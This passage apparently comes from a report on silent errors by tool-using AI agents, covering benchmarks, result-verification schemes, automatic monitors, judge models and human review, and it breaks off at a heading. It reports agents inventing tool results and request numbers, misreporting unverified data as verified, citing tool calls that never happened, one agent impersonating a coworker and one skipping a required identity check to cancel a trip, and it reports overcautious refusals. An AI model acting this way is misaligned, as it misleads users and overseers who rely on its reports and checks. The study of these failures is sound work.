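*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests agents that operate scientific software through the screen, keyboard and command line. Its 146 tasks include simulating a flow, analysing tissue images and drawing molecules. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, averaging 73.7% with partial credit, while Claude Opus 5 scored 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra 57.4%.

Many of the failures were easy to notice. Of 1,100 runs that fell short of full credit, 667 produced no result to grade, 33 produced an invalid file and 400 produced a file with wrong content. But the three top scorers and GPT-5.6 Sol produced no result in only 1 to 25% of their runs, so their users have more reason to worry about wrong content.

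In one chemistry task, Claude Opus 5 had to turn a drawing of a large ring-shaped molecule, archangiumide, into a file that chemistry software could read. Such drawings use solid and hatched wedges to show which bonds point towards the viewer and which point away. The agent got the atoms and their connections right but inverted the arrangement around at least one atom, so the file described a different molecule. It then converted its structure to another format and back, and recalculated the chemical formula and a standard identifier. These checks all started from the structure the agent had written, so they repeated its mistake. The formula also couldn't have revealed the error, because inverting an atom's arrangement leaves the formula unchanged.

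The same agent got every row right in a table of 17 variants of the drug lenacapavir. It enlarged the relevant part of the page whenever something was unclear, checked the values against the column headings and footnotes, and confirmed that the spatial arrangements were the ones it intended. The two runs were about equally long, at 68 and 70 steps. *OSWorld-Science* attributes the difference to evidence from outside the agent's reconstruction, and recommends comparing each uncertain atom directly with the wedges in the drawing before converting the structure.

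## Skipped tool calls and misreported results

An agent can get every earlier step right and still give the user a number that no tool returned. For the savings question, it could guess 13,400 without calling the calculator, or receive 13,382.26 and report 13,328.26. It could also report the right number and then give advice that contradicts it. An exact tool can't prevent these errors because it doesn't control whether the agent calls it or how the agent uses the result.

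### An answer without a calculation

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to an electricity grid. One of its tools finds the most power a given point in the grid can take. The tool simulates the grid at the midpoint of a range, keeps the upper half if the grid stays within its safety limits and the lower half if it doesn't, and repeats. Eight or nine rounds narrow a range of 500 megawatts (MW) to about 1 MW.

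During development, an agent built on DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the largest load that one point in a standard test grid could take. It didn't call the tool, and its answer was about 127 MW, about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW.

Shamseldein responded by adding three safeguards. First, the prompt forbids the language model to state a specific figure for any part of the grid unless a tool produced it in the current conversation or it is a well-known published standard. Second, an ordinary program recognises questions about capacity before they reach the language model, asks the user for any missing details, and runs the search itself. Third, a validator scans the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no analytical tool ran during that turn, it adds a warning that the user should request a simulation.

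Only the forced routing makes a skipped call impossible, and it covers only the questions that the program recognises. The validator has wider coverage but several gaps:

- It checks whether a tool ran, not whether the number came from it. If the agent simulates the voltages and then invents a capacity of 127 MW, the validator adds no warning.
- It knows a fixed set of patterns, so an unusual phrasing such as "well over a hundred megawatts" could escape it.
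- It excuses a number if a safe phrase, such as a reference to an industry standard, appears within a window of 150 characters. An invented figure could benefit from a genuine standard mentioned nearby.

Shamseldein tested the routing and the validator by switching both off and asking DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 eight capacity questions each. Both models still called the search tool every time, and the validator's patterns found no invented numbers with or without the two layers. The test therefore doesn't show whether the layers are needed to prevent fabrication, since zero failures in eight questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to about a third. The routing did cut DeepSeek-R1's average response time from 94 to 28 seconds.

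### Skipped calls, ignored results and invented additions

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often agents skip a tool they need and how often they mishandle its result. The benchmark has 750 tasks that require a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each of these, the tool returns a value, such as an unexpected share price, chosen to differ from the one a language model would probably remember, so an answer from memory is wrong. Another 250 tasks offer the same tools but need none of them.

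A rule-based program and two language models classified each response by majority vote. A response counts as a skipped call if the model made no valid call, as an ignored result if it called the tool but didn't use the returned data, and as a fabrication if it added structured details, such as a date or a status, that the tool hadn't returned. The table gives percentages for five of the 19 models.

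| Language model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

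Skipping tool calls was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and no model added invented details in more than 2.4% of tasks. The two Llama models called tools on most tasks that needed none, but they also had many skipped calls on tasks that needed tools. Some of these may have been attempts in the wrong format, because an invalid call counts as a skip.

Models ignored tool results much more often in some fields than in others. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate measured by the rule-based program was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use share prices and company valuations they remember instead of the tool's figures. The program also marks some correct answers as wrong because they reword the result, so the finance figure is probably too high.

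An agent can be right to override a tool, since tools sometimes return wrong values. The tools in Soni's test return clean results, and the test rewards an agent for accepting every one, however surprising. But disturbed tool output caused the most trouble for the seven models that Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested in *ToolRobustBench*.

Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid calls on the tasks that required a tool, though for one of them the software that reads tool calls may partly explain this. Some of the two models' answers still began with "Per", followed by a tool's name and plausible values. A user who sees only the answer couldn't tell such a citation from a real one, but the trajectory (the full record of the agent's steps) would show that no call took place.

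The models in this test are mostly small or from 2025, and each task allowed only one round of tool use. The best agents of late 2026 may skip fewer calls, but longer tasks give them more chances to skip one.

### When the required tool is missing or broken

When an agent cannot make the call it needs, it should stop and tell the user, but some agents use another tool or invent the result. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. In some pairs the change removes a required tool, and in others it makes a tool return errors.

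On average, the 17 language models handled both tasks correctly in 67% of the pairs with a missing tool and 56% of the pairs with a broken one. Most other kinds of problem in the benchmark were harder, such as conflicting evidence, where the average was 28%. When Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could complete the normal version of a task, they always declined the version with the missing tool. GPT-4o did so less than half the time.

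Liu and colleagues describe individual runs that went wrong in different ways:

- **Invention.** A disaster-relief task required the agent to verify that supplies were available before requesting them, but the verification tool was missing. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools at all. It reported 1,200 bottles of water, 450 medical kits and the reference number of a request that didn't exist.
- **Silent substitution.** Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o had to read a student's financial-aid application without the tool for reading it. They used other tools instead. Gemini reported that the application showed no payment schedule, although its substitute tool returned only information about exemptions.
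- **Disclosure without stopping.** In a task that required a word count, an agent told the user that the counting tool was missing, then carried out the later steps anyway.
- **A detour around a safeguard.** A user wanted to cancel a trip, but only if a verification tool confirmed the traveller's identity. That tool was broken. Claude Opus 4.7 never called it, checked the identity in the user's account record and cancelled. GPT-5.5 tried the tool five times, got five errors and also cancelled, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused.

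The substitute check in the last case might have identified the traveller correctly. But the user had made cancellation conditional on a specific check, and the agent replaced that check without permission.

Stricter instructions can help, but they can also make a model too cautious. Liu and colleagues added a strict paragraph to the prompt, including a rule never to substitute another tool for a required one. Across all kinds of problem, the share of pairs handled correctly rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and its score fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it began to refuse many tasks that it should have completed.

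*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested eight types of tool failure in 16 fields, always in cases where the agent had no other way to get the requested value. Agents' honesty depended most on whether the tool signalled its failure. An audit of nine widely used agent frameworks found that none specified what the language model should do when a tool fails. An added instruction cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten and made the agent output a flag that other software can read. Developers can therefore reduce dishonest answers considerably by making tools return a clear error when they fail and by telling the agent to report it.

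### Scores that may not match the run

In data science, a report often summarises hundreds of lines of output, and readers seldom compare the two. *DSAEval* (2026) used language models to judge the code and reports that agents produced for 641 problems. In one case, MiMo-V2-Flash reported an average error of 77.28% when forecasting a series of power readings, compared with 2.62% for the reference solution. The judge wrote that the code had not produced the reported scores.

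That verdict is doubtful, and the agent more likely made a bad forecast and reported it accurately. According to the same comment, the code calculates the scores correctly. The report's forecasts are between 5.2 and 222.4, while the actual readings are between 347.1 and 686.8, which fits an error of that size. Searching the saved output for "77.28" would settle the matter, and an ordinary program could run the same check on every number in a report.

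Such a search wouldn't catch a correct number with a wrong interpretation. *DSAEval* audited the runs that fell short of full marks and found that 41.8% had weaknesses in charts or the interpretation of results. Only incomplete coverage of the requirements was more common, at 52.1%.

### Decisions that contradict the agent's own numbers

After receiving a result, an agent often has to use it to make a decision, such as whether to approve a connection to the grid, and it can get even a simple comparison wrong. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with poker, where agents had to write down their inputs, the rule and their decision before each move.

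The inputs were the estimated chance of winning and the pot odds. Pot odds are the amount the player must pay to stay in, divided by the pot after that payment. For example, paying 10 into a pot of 50 gives pot odds of 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (pay to stay in).

In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down a 0.42 chance of winning, pot odds of 0.167 and the correct rule. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. The agent called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

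Wang compared the agents' moves with the moves the rule gives when a simulation supplies the chance of winning. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 653 errors with complete notes, 33.4% were decisions that didn't follow from its own inputs and rule. The rest came from poor estimates of the chance of winning or from close decisions. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share was 8.4% of 466 errors. Decisions that didn't follow from the agent's own inputs and rule made up 11.3% of all Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions with complete notes and 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

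Of Claude Haiku 4.5's contradictions, 99.5% were too cautious, whereas random slips would go in both directions. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically, without reconsidering the hand, cut contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The agents departed from their announced decision in only 0.7% of Haiku's cases and 1.4% of DeepSeek's, so a check that compares only the announced decision with the action would miss these contradictions.

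The agent stated the rule as its basis for the decision and then departed from it, although the rule is a crude guide to poker and a good player might have reasons to call. Wang tested only two models and used the agents' own estimates instead of a tool's results, so the rates may differ in other work. When the rule is explicit, a straightforward remedy is to have software apply it. *Grid-Mind* does this for its approvals. A program compares the simulation with the safety limits and issues the verdict, and the language model only explains it.

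### Tying each displayed number to its source

A user interface can check whether an agent has copied a number correctly. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a procedure for this, developed at the World Bank. It works as follows:

1. A lookup tool returns each figure in a record, called a claim. The record contains an identifier, the value, its unit, what it measures, and the place and time it refers to.
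2. The language model writes its answer and puts each number from the tool inside a tag with the record's identifier.
3. Before the answer appears, an ordinary program looks up the identifier and compares the number in the tag with the value in the record.
4. The interface adds a verification mark if the two agree and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears with neither.

In Solatorio's demonstration, a user asks how much the economy of the Philippines grew in 2024. The tool returns 5.69201612823412%, and the language model writes 5.69%. The program adds a warning because it was set to require an exact match. If it allowed rounding to two decimals, 5.69 would pass and 5.96 would still fail. A developer can also allow scale words such as "thousand", or a margin of error for numbers introduced by "about". The rule can be chosen to fit the number, such as an exact match for a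 drug dose or rounding to one decimal for economic growth.

The rounding rule can accept wrong answers because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the source value is 5.692 and a developer allows rounding to whole numbers, "6%" passes, but so does "6.4%", since 6.4 also rounds to 6. It would be safer to round only the source value and require the displayed number to equal the result.

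The language model can't add the mark. If it types a tick or the word "verified" after an invented number, the program ignores this and still compares the values. The procedure is also more precise than *Grid-Mind*'s validator, because it checks each number separately instead of accepting all of them once a tool has run. An invented 127 MW would have no matching record, so it could not receive a mark, though the user would still see the figure.

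The mark proves only that the displayed number matches the value in a particular record, which may not answer the user's question. Suppose the user wants to know how much output per person grew. The 5.69% is growth in total output, which differs if the population also grew. The agent can present it as growth per person and still receive the mark, just as the agents in the tests by Yadav and colleagues put the user's label on true figures that measured something else. The program also doesn't check the surrounding sentence, so "The economy grew by 5.69% in 2023" would pass even though the record is for 2024. The user could notice the wrong year by opening the record's details, but the mark may discourage them from looking.

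The procedure's coverage depends on how reliably the language model adds the tags. Solatorio reports that early experiments were encouraging but gives no measured rate. The procedure also doesn't yet cover numbers that the agent derives from several records. In the savings example, the interest is 13,382.26 − 10,000 = 3,382.26. If the calculator returns only the final balance, the interest has no record and appears without a mark. A developer can fix this by having the tool also return the interest as a separate record.

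## Automatic checks and monitoring

An automatic check compares an agent's work with something else, and it can find an error only if the error makes the two differ. Most of the sense checks in MBABench-2.0 compared parts of a workbook with each other, so they missed any mistake that was consistent throughout the workbook. The choice of what to compare the work with therefore matters more than the number of checks.

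### Five things to compare with

The table lists five kinds of comparison, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding, with the savings question as the example.

| What the work is compared with | Savings example | Errors it can find | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | The program runs and returns a number | Invalid code, missing files, calculations that never finish | Anything that runs |
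| Known limits and conservation laws | At a rate of 0%, the balance stays at 10,000 | Broken equations, lost or double-counted amounts, impossible values | A consistent solution to a different problem |
| Expected behaviour | The account earns interest five times, and more each year | Methods and formulations that break a rule someone wrote down | Wrong inputs, and breaches of rules nobody wrote down |
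| An independent rebuild | A second agent answers the same request | Slips and choices that the two builds don't share | Errors in the shared request or data, and shared habits |
| A reference solution | An expert's answer of 13,382.26 | Any error that changes the compared result enough | Errors in the reference itself |

The loop that runs four times passes the first two checks, because at 0% the balance stays at 10,000 however many times the loop runs. It fails the third check because the account earns interest only four times. Simple interest also fails the third check, because it pays 600 every year. The rate of 0.6% passes all three, and a second agent rebuilding the calculation will find the error only if it goes back to the bank's document. If the user wanted purchasing power, the reference solution is also wrong unless its author knew that.

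The MooseBench verifier belongs near the bottom of the table because a specification, like a reference, can contain errors. Reference solutions also exist mainly in tests, since someone who already had the right answer would rarely need the agent.

### Factory models that run but answer wrongly

In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) tested several of these comparisons on the same tasks. A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a part, and planners use it to predict how much a factory will produce. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 received short descriptions of 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to two real production lines. The agents built each model in SimuLean, a simulator the two researchers designed for agents.

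A program then ran each finished model 100 times and compared it with the researchers' reference model. A model counted as valid if its output and how busy its machines and workers were came within 5% of the reference, and its queue lengths and waiting times came within 15%. Of the 243 attempts, 207 produced valid models, six ended when the agent reached a limit on how much text it could process, and 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

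| Silent error | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Counting an operator as busy during a break | 15 |
| Doubling a demand figure that was already doubled | 9 |
| Using the wrong unit of time | 3 |
| Adding a priority rule that the description didn't contain | 2 |
| Handling a forklift differently from the description | 1 |

In the most common error, the agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but didn't stop the operator. If a part was unfinished when the break began, the operator stayed assigned to it, and the simulator counted the break as work. The operator appeared to be busy 94% of the time instead of 88%, although output and queues were correct. Another error came from a description that said demand "has doubled" when the starting model already contained the higher figure. All nine attempts at that task doubled it again. The researchers call the description ambiguous, so the request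 is as much at fault as the agents.

They compared three checks on these models and on 45 defects that they had planted in correct models.

| Check | Silent errors flagged (of 30) | Valid models flagged (of 207) | Planted defects found (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model builds and runs | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparison with the reference model | 30 | 0 | 32 |

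The behavioural checks combine the second and third rows of the earlier table. One applies Little's law, by which the average number of parts in a line equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 20 parts arrive per hour and each stays half an hour, the line should hold 10 on average. Another check requires that no operator be busy while the workstation is stopped, and it alone caught all 15 operator errors without a false alarm.

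Among the other 15 silent errors, the checks flagged only one, and only because the test run happened to be short. The other 14 produced models that were internally consistent but described a different factory. The researchers had seen the failures before they wrote the checks, so 16 out of 30 is probably better than the checks would do on new kinds of error. Rules written after a failure are still useful because they will catch the same mistake next time.

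The reference comparison caught all 30 silent errors because the study defines a silent error as a disagreement with the reference. Its result on the planted defects is more informative. It found 32 of 45 and missed the others, presumably because they changed the measured results by less than the permitted margin.

More precise instructions may have prevented the most common error. The same agent wrote models for six of the tasks in SimPy, a Python library. Its instructions for SimPy defined every measure, and counted an operator as busy when "working on a part". All 18 SimPy models were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean, where all three failures were due to the operator error. The two tools differ in other ways, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

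### An error in a published expert model

The closest substitute for a reference solution, when a new problem has none, is a second build of the model. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tried this on a robotised welding workshop that makes parts for jackets, the steel frames under offshore wind turbines. Experts had already published a simulation of the workshop, built in the commercial program FlexSim. Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt the workshop nine times from a specification of about 2,400 words, six times in SimuLean and three times in SimPy.

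The published model gave 4.84 working days per jacket, while the three SimPy models gave 5.11 to 5.14. An error in one build was unlikely to have raised all three results by the same 6%, so the researchers checked the published model stage by stage. They found that one assembly step occupied a crane in the wrong part of the building. With this corrected, the published model gave 4.98 days. Nine further builds from a corrected specification gave 4.96 to 5.00.

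The specification took its crane rule from the published model, so the first nine builds repeated the error. A disagreement about the total led the researchers to the error. The corrected specification also changed two other handling rules, so the crane correction alone may not explain the later agreement.

Before the correction, the SimuLean models closest to the published figure were ones whose agents had simplified some of the rules, so choosing the model that best matched the literature would have meant choosing one of those.

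The builds were not fully independent because one language model made all of them from the same specification, which a co-author of the published model had written. A disagreement between two models also doesn't show which one is wrong. But a SimPy rebuild took about 14 minutes and cost about 2 dollars, so building a model twice is practical for any decision that matters.

### Contrary evidence that agents ignored

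An agent's own record sometimes contains the information needed to catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. Claude read each trajectory in full and followed a written protocol to identify the earliest fault that led to the failure. It also recorded any evidence against that fault and which safeguards could have caught it.

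The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. The largest groups were wrong decisions made with adequate information (40 runs) and invented facts or results (25 runs). In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of those runs (88%). In 41 the agents never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported them as verified.

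The 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence, because the study included only failed runs and left out every run in which an agent noticed the problem and recovered. Evidence also looks clearer to an annotator who knows that the run failed. No person checked a sample of the annotations. For 88 of the runs, people had separately marked the decisive mistake. Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs and earlier in most of the others.

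The next table shows how often Claude judged that a safeguard would have reached the fault, meaning it would have had the relevant evidence and covered the affected part of the system. Several safeguards could reach the same fault, but only one counted as the most direct.

| Safeguard | Would have reached the fault (% of runs) | Most direct safeguard (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74 | 11 |
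| A written task contract, fixed at the start | 67 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 43 | 17 |
| A rule that ends stalled runs | 40 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38 | 20 |
| Human review | 33 | 0 |
| Tests with known answers | 21 | 8 |

Requiring a source was the most common direct remedy because it would have blocked invented facts. Nobody reran the agents with any of these safeguards, so the percentages are upper limits on what each safeguard could have prevented. A judge may have the evidence and still miss the error, as the agents did.

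### Language models as judges of a run

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models find errors in records of agents' runs. Annotators experienced in debugging software marked 841 errors in 148 runs, and eight language models then had to name the type and location of each one. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on code repairs. The average code-repair run was more than 600,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and three of the models couldn't process the full record. Scores were lower on longer runs.

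Part of the difficulty came from asking one judge to look for every kind of error at once. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the work among six judges, all using Claude Sonnet 4. One checked whether the agent followed its plan, for example, and another whether it called its tools correctly. The team also removed repeated messages from the record. On 59 of TRAIL's research runs, the six judges together found 95% of the 281 marked errors and correctly located 86%. A single judge found 55% and correctly located 49%.

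These figures can't be compared directly with TRAIL's 18%, because people decided whether a judge's comment covered an error, and the judge didn't have to name the error's type. Under a stricter automatic grader, the share for the tool-calling judge fell from 97% to 79%. Depending on the judge, 37% to 88% of flags matched a marked error, though some of the others pointed to real errors that the annotators had missed. Most of the team works at Snowflake, a data company that builds its own agents.

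Finding the step where a run went wrong is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) compared many methods, including eleven language-model judges, on 126 failed runs. The best method named the decisive step in 45% of cases, while a random guess would be right in 12%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) planted failures in 303 successful runs. GPT-5.1 found the exact step in about 3% of them when it read the whole run at once. A system with separate checks for ten types of failure found it in about 30%.

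On naturally occurring failures, however, that system did no better with GPT-5.1 than a judge that read one step after another. Bi and colleagues note that a chain of mistakes may have no single decisive step. One annotator might mark where the wrong idea began, and another where the agent could no longer recover. GPT-5.1 also did not consistently outperform the older GPT-4o in their results. The strongest judges of late 2026 may do better, but even a more capable judge needs the right information. Judges caught most mislabelled figures only after Yadav and colleagues gave them a data dictionary.

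### Shared blind spots

Adding a second judge helps less if both miss the same errors. Suppose that a user sees only the answers that two checkers accept. Neither checker can recognise 40% of the agent's errors, and each catches 80% of the rest. One checker alone catches 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of the errors and lets 52% through. If the two made their mistakes independently, 0.52 × 0.52 = 27% of the errors would pass both. The true figure is

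0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.424,

or 42%. A third checker of the same kind lowers this only to 40.5%, and no number of them can bring it below 40%. A different kind of check that catches just half of all errors, including half of those the first two can't recognise, would cut it from 42% to 21%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Let α be the probability that a checker accepts a particular wrong answer. Some errors are easy to spot and have a low α, while others have an α near 1. After k checks, the share of errors that survive is the average of αᵏ. Someone who assumes the checks are independent averages α first and then raises the result to the power k, which gives a smaller number. The gap grows with every check because the errors that survive are the ones the checker tends to accept.

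In one of Han's examples, half of the agent's answers are right, each check catches 70% of the errors, and any two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers accepted after five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many. Checks also reject some right answers, so if right answers that nearly always pass are rarer than errors that nearly always pass, adding checks eventually increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

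The 40% in the first example is an assumption, but there is evidence that language models are worse at catching their own errors than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six language models on wrong answers to questions about medical images. The models judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, its odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For a model that accepts 30% of other models' errors, this would mean accepting about 50 to 79% of its own.

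Using a different language model as the reviewer may not make the review independent enough. Han cites Kohli (2026), who found that nine judges from seven model families supplied about as much information as two independent votes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) separates four kinds of independence: the reviewer hasn't seen the original conversation, has no memory of earlier reviews, isn't subordinate to the agent, and is a different model. It warns that a different model doesn't guarantee different errors. Han recommends also changing the kind of evidence, for example by using a tool or an outside source.

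### Mathematical checks on simulations

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system in which one agent turns a request into a specification and another writes and runs the simulation. Between them, a Judge Agent applies established mathematical tests. Before the run, it checks that the units agree, that the starting and boundary conditions are compatible, that the problem has a stable solution, and that the chosen numerical method will converge to it. Afterwards, it checks whether the result respects conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits, and how well it satisfies the equations.

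Yang tested the system on 134 problems. Without the Judge, 56 of them (42%) ended in a silent error. The checks before the run reduced this to eight (6%), and the checks afterwards to two (1.5%).

| Source of the problems | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems used to design the checks | 12 |
| Problems from 12 outside scientists | 72 |
| Inputs written to make the system fail | 50 |

The outside scientists' problems are the best evidence, because Yang fixed the criteria beforehand and an independent coordinator collected the tasks. The system succeeded on 64 of the 72 (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. Of the other eight, it rejected five, ran out of memory on two and gave a wrong answer on one.

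Both remaining silent errors occurred in problems with several valid solutions. For example, a column under too much load can buckle left or right, and either result satisfies the equations. Checking the equations therefore doesn't show which way the real column will buckle.

Yang is the study's only author and works for the company that develops the system, a conflict of interest the paper declares. The results also depend on the specification, which a language model writes. That model wrote the wrong equations for 4 of 20 difficult requests. The paper states in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75%. With two errors in 134 problems, the true error rate on similar problems could be as high as about 5%.

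The checks did far better here than on the factory models, probably because many physical problems come with standard equations and known laws, while no law determines when a particular factory operator takes a break. However, a wrong but plausible coefficient, the most common violation in MooseBench, could satisfy every conservation law.

### What a run should log

An agent's final answer seldom contains enough to check it, so the software around the agent should keep a record as it works. For TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues recorded their runs in a format based on OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard in which each step has its own entry and identifier. This lets a judge or a program point to the exact step it objects to. The failures described so far suggest what the record should contain:

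- **The request and the agent's interpretation of it,** with any later changes. Without these, a reviewer can't tell a wrong calculation from a correct answer to another question.
- **Every tool call,** with its exact inputs and the unedited result, including errors and retries.
- **The source, date and unit of each input.**
- **The code or input file, the software version and the random seed,** which is the number that fixes a simulation's random draws. In SimuLean, the same model and seed always give the same result, so a changed result means that the model changed.
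- **What ended the run and which program wrote the final answer.**

The last item can matter a great deal, as Wang and colleagues found when they searched the records of 58 runs of one system for a particular crash. In 26 of the runs, a content filter at the language model's provider had stopped the main agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The original dataset lists other agents as the cause of most of these failures. This finding comes from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

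A record also has to be short enough for someone to read. Most agents in the factory study built their models entirely through commands such as "add element" and "connect", with a median of just under 50 commands per model. A reviewer can follow a list of these commands more easily than a new program.

### When to stop a run

Some conditions justify stopping the agent at once, such as the failure of a tool the task requires, a missing value the answer depends on, or a result that violates a conservation law. The agent should also stop before taking any irreversible action that depends on an unconfirmed assumption. Ordinary software can enforce these rules without relying on a language model.

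A stall rule, which limits consecutive steps without new information, is just as simple. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a coworker called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply until the run ended. A stall rule would have ended the wait much sooner.

Most silent errors don't break any such rule, so a monitor has to estimate whether a run is going wrong before it finishes. Zhao and colleagues tested methods for doing this at several points in each run. They measured how often a method gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method averaged 0.82 on code repairs but 0.65 on customer-service tasks.

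Even a fairly good monitor will flag many sound runs if errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are going wrong, and the monitor flags 60% of those and 10% of the others. It flags 30 bad runs and 95 sound ones, so only 24% of its alarms are justified. Whether to stop at an alarm depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer means a loss of 100 units and stopping means a loss of 10, continuing after an alarm has an expected loss of 0.24 × 100 = 24, more than the loss from stopping, so the run should stop. If a wrong answer means a loss of only 30, the expected loss is 7.2, so the run should continue and deliver its answer with a warning.

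The timing of checks matters because faults tend to enter early and become visible late. Good times to check are after the agent has written down its interpretation, after it has loaded the data, and after it has produced its first result. Rules can run at every step, but judges are slower. Bi and colleagues' system took about 25 seconds to examine a four-step run and about 750 seconds to examine a 120-step run.

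Stopping a run doesn't repair it, so someone or something has to correct whatever was wrong before the run restarts. In the 95 failed runs, something flagged a problem in 29 and the agents tried a new plan or another remedy in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back. Returning the agent to a saved state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

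## What human reviewers catch

A person can check an agent's work before it starts, while it runs, when it delivers an answer, and later from the records. What they can see at each point limits which errors they can find, however careful they are.

| Stage | What the person sees | Errors they could notice | Errors they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The agent's reading of the request and its proposed method | A misread request, an unsuitable method | Faulty data, slips in the code, a misreported result |
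| Supervising a run | Each step as it happens | A wrong source, a skipped tool call, an action on the wrong target | Faults in code or data that nobody opens |
| Reviewing a result | The answer, and sometimes the data and code | Missing parts, implausible values, an answer to another question | Plausible errors whose evidence isn't supplied |
| Auditing afterwards | The full record, and sometimes the real outcome | Most errors, including patterns across many runs | Anything that the software didn't log |

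Someone asked to approve the plan for the savings question can object to its use of simple interest, but can't yet know that the agent will load a rate of 0.6% instead of 6%.

### Approving a plan

Plan approval catches the same errors as restating the task for approval, and also catches errors in the method. It can't ensure that the agent's code follows the plan. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes with a retinal disease. That study estimated how long eyes took to reach or lose a certain level of vision, and which factors affected this. In nine runs, the agent wrote and then carried out its own statistical plan.

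All nine plans named the right statistical methods. But in seven of the nine analyses, the code left 184 eyes out of the first group, which should have had 5,978. The code used a strict inequality where the original analysis didn't, as when a program keeps values above zero and drops those equal to zero. The median time to reach good vision still came out correctly at about two years, so the missing eyes couldn't be detected from this headline figure.

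The two best plans led to the worst results. One specified that vision should enter the formula as a continuous number, but the code sorted it into categories and crashed. The other excluded the number of injections from the formula, but the code included it and estimated a hazard ratio of 1.329 for better starting vision instead of 1.434. The least specific plan led to the correct group of eyes. Nine plans are too few to show that plan quality never matters, but having a person approve the plan would have caught none of these errors.

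In nine further runs, the researchers gave the agent a detailed plan. Seven of the eight completed analyses then had the right number of eyes in the first group. But the agent again put the injection count into formulas, although the plan excluded it and explained why. The researchers also found wrong rules for censoring, which is how an analysis handles patients who leave a study before the event of interest occurs. None of these errors produced a warning.

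In one run, the agent reversed a relationship and reported that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time. A clinician could find that sentence suspicious but would need the code to find the cause. The team therefore recommends that an expert compare the formula in the code with the plan and check the rules for including patients in the analysis. The team measured the agent's errors but did not measure how many of them such an expert would catch.

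### Supervising a run

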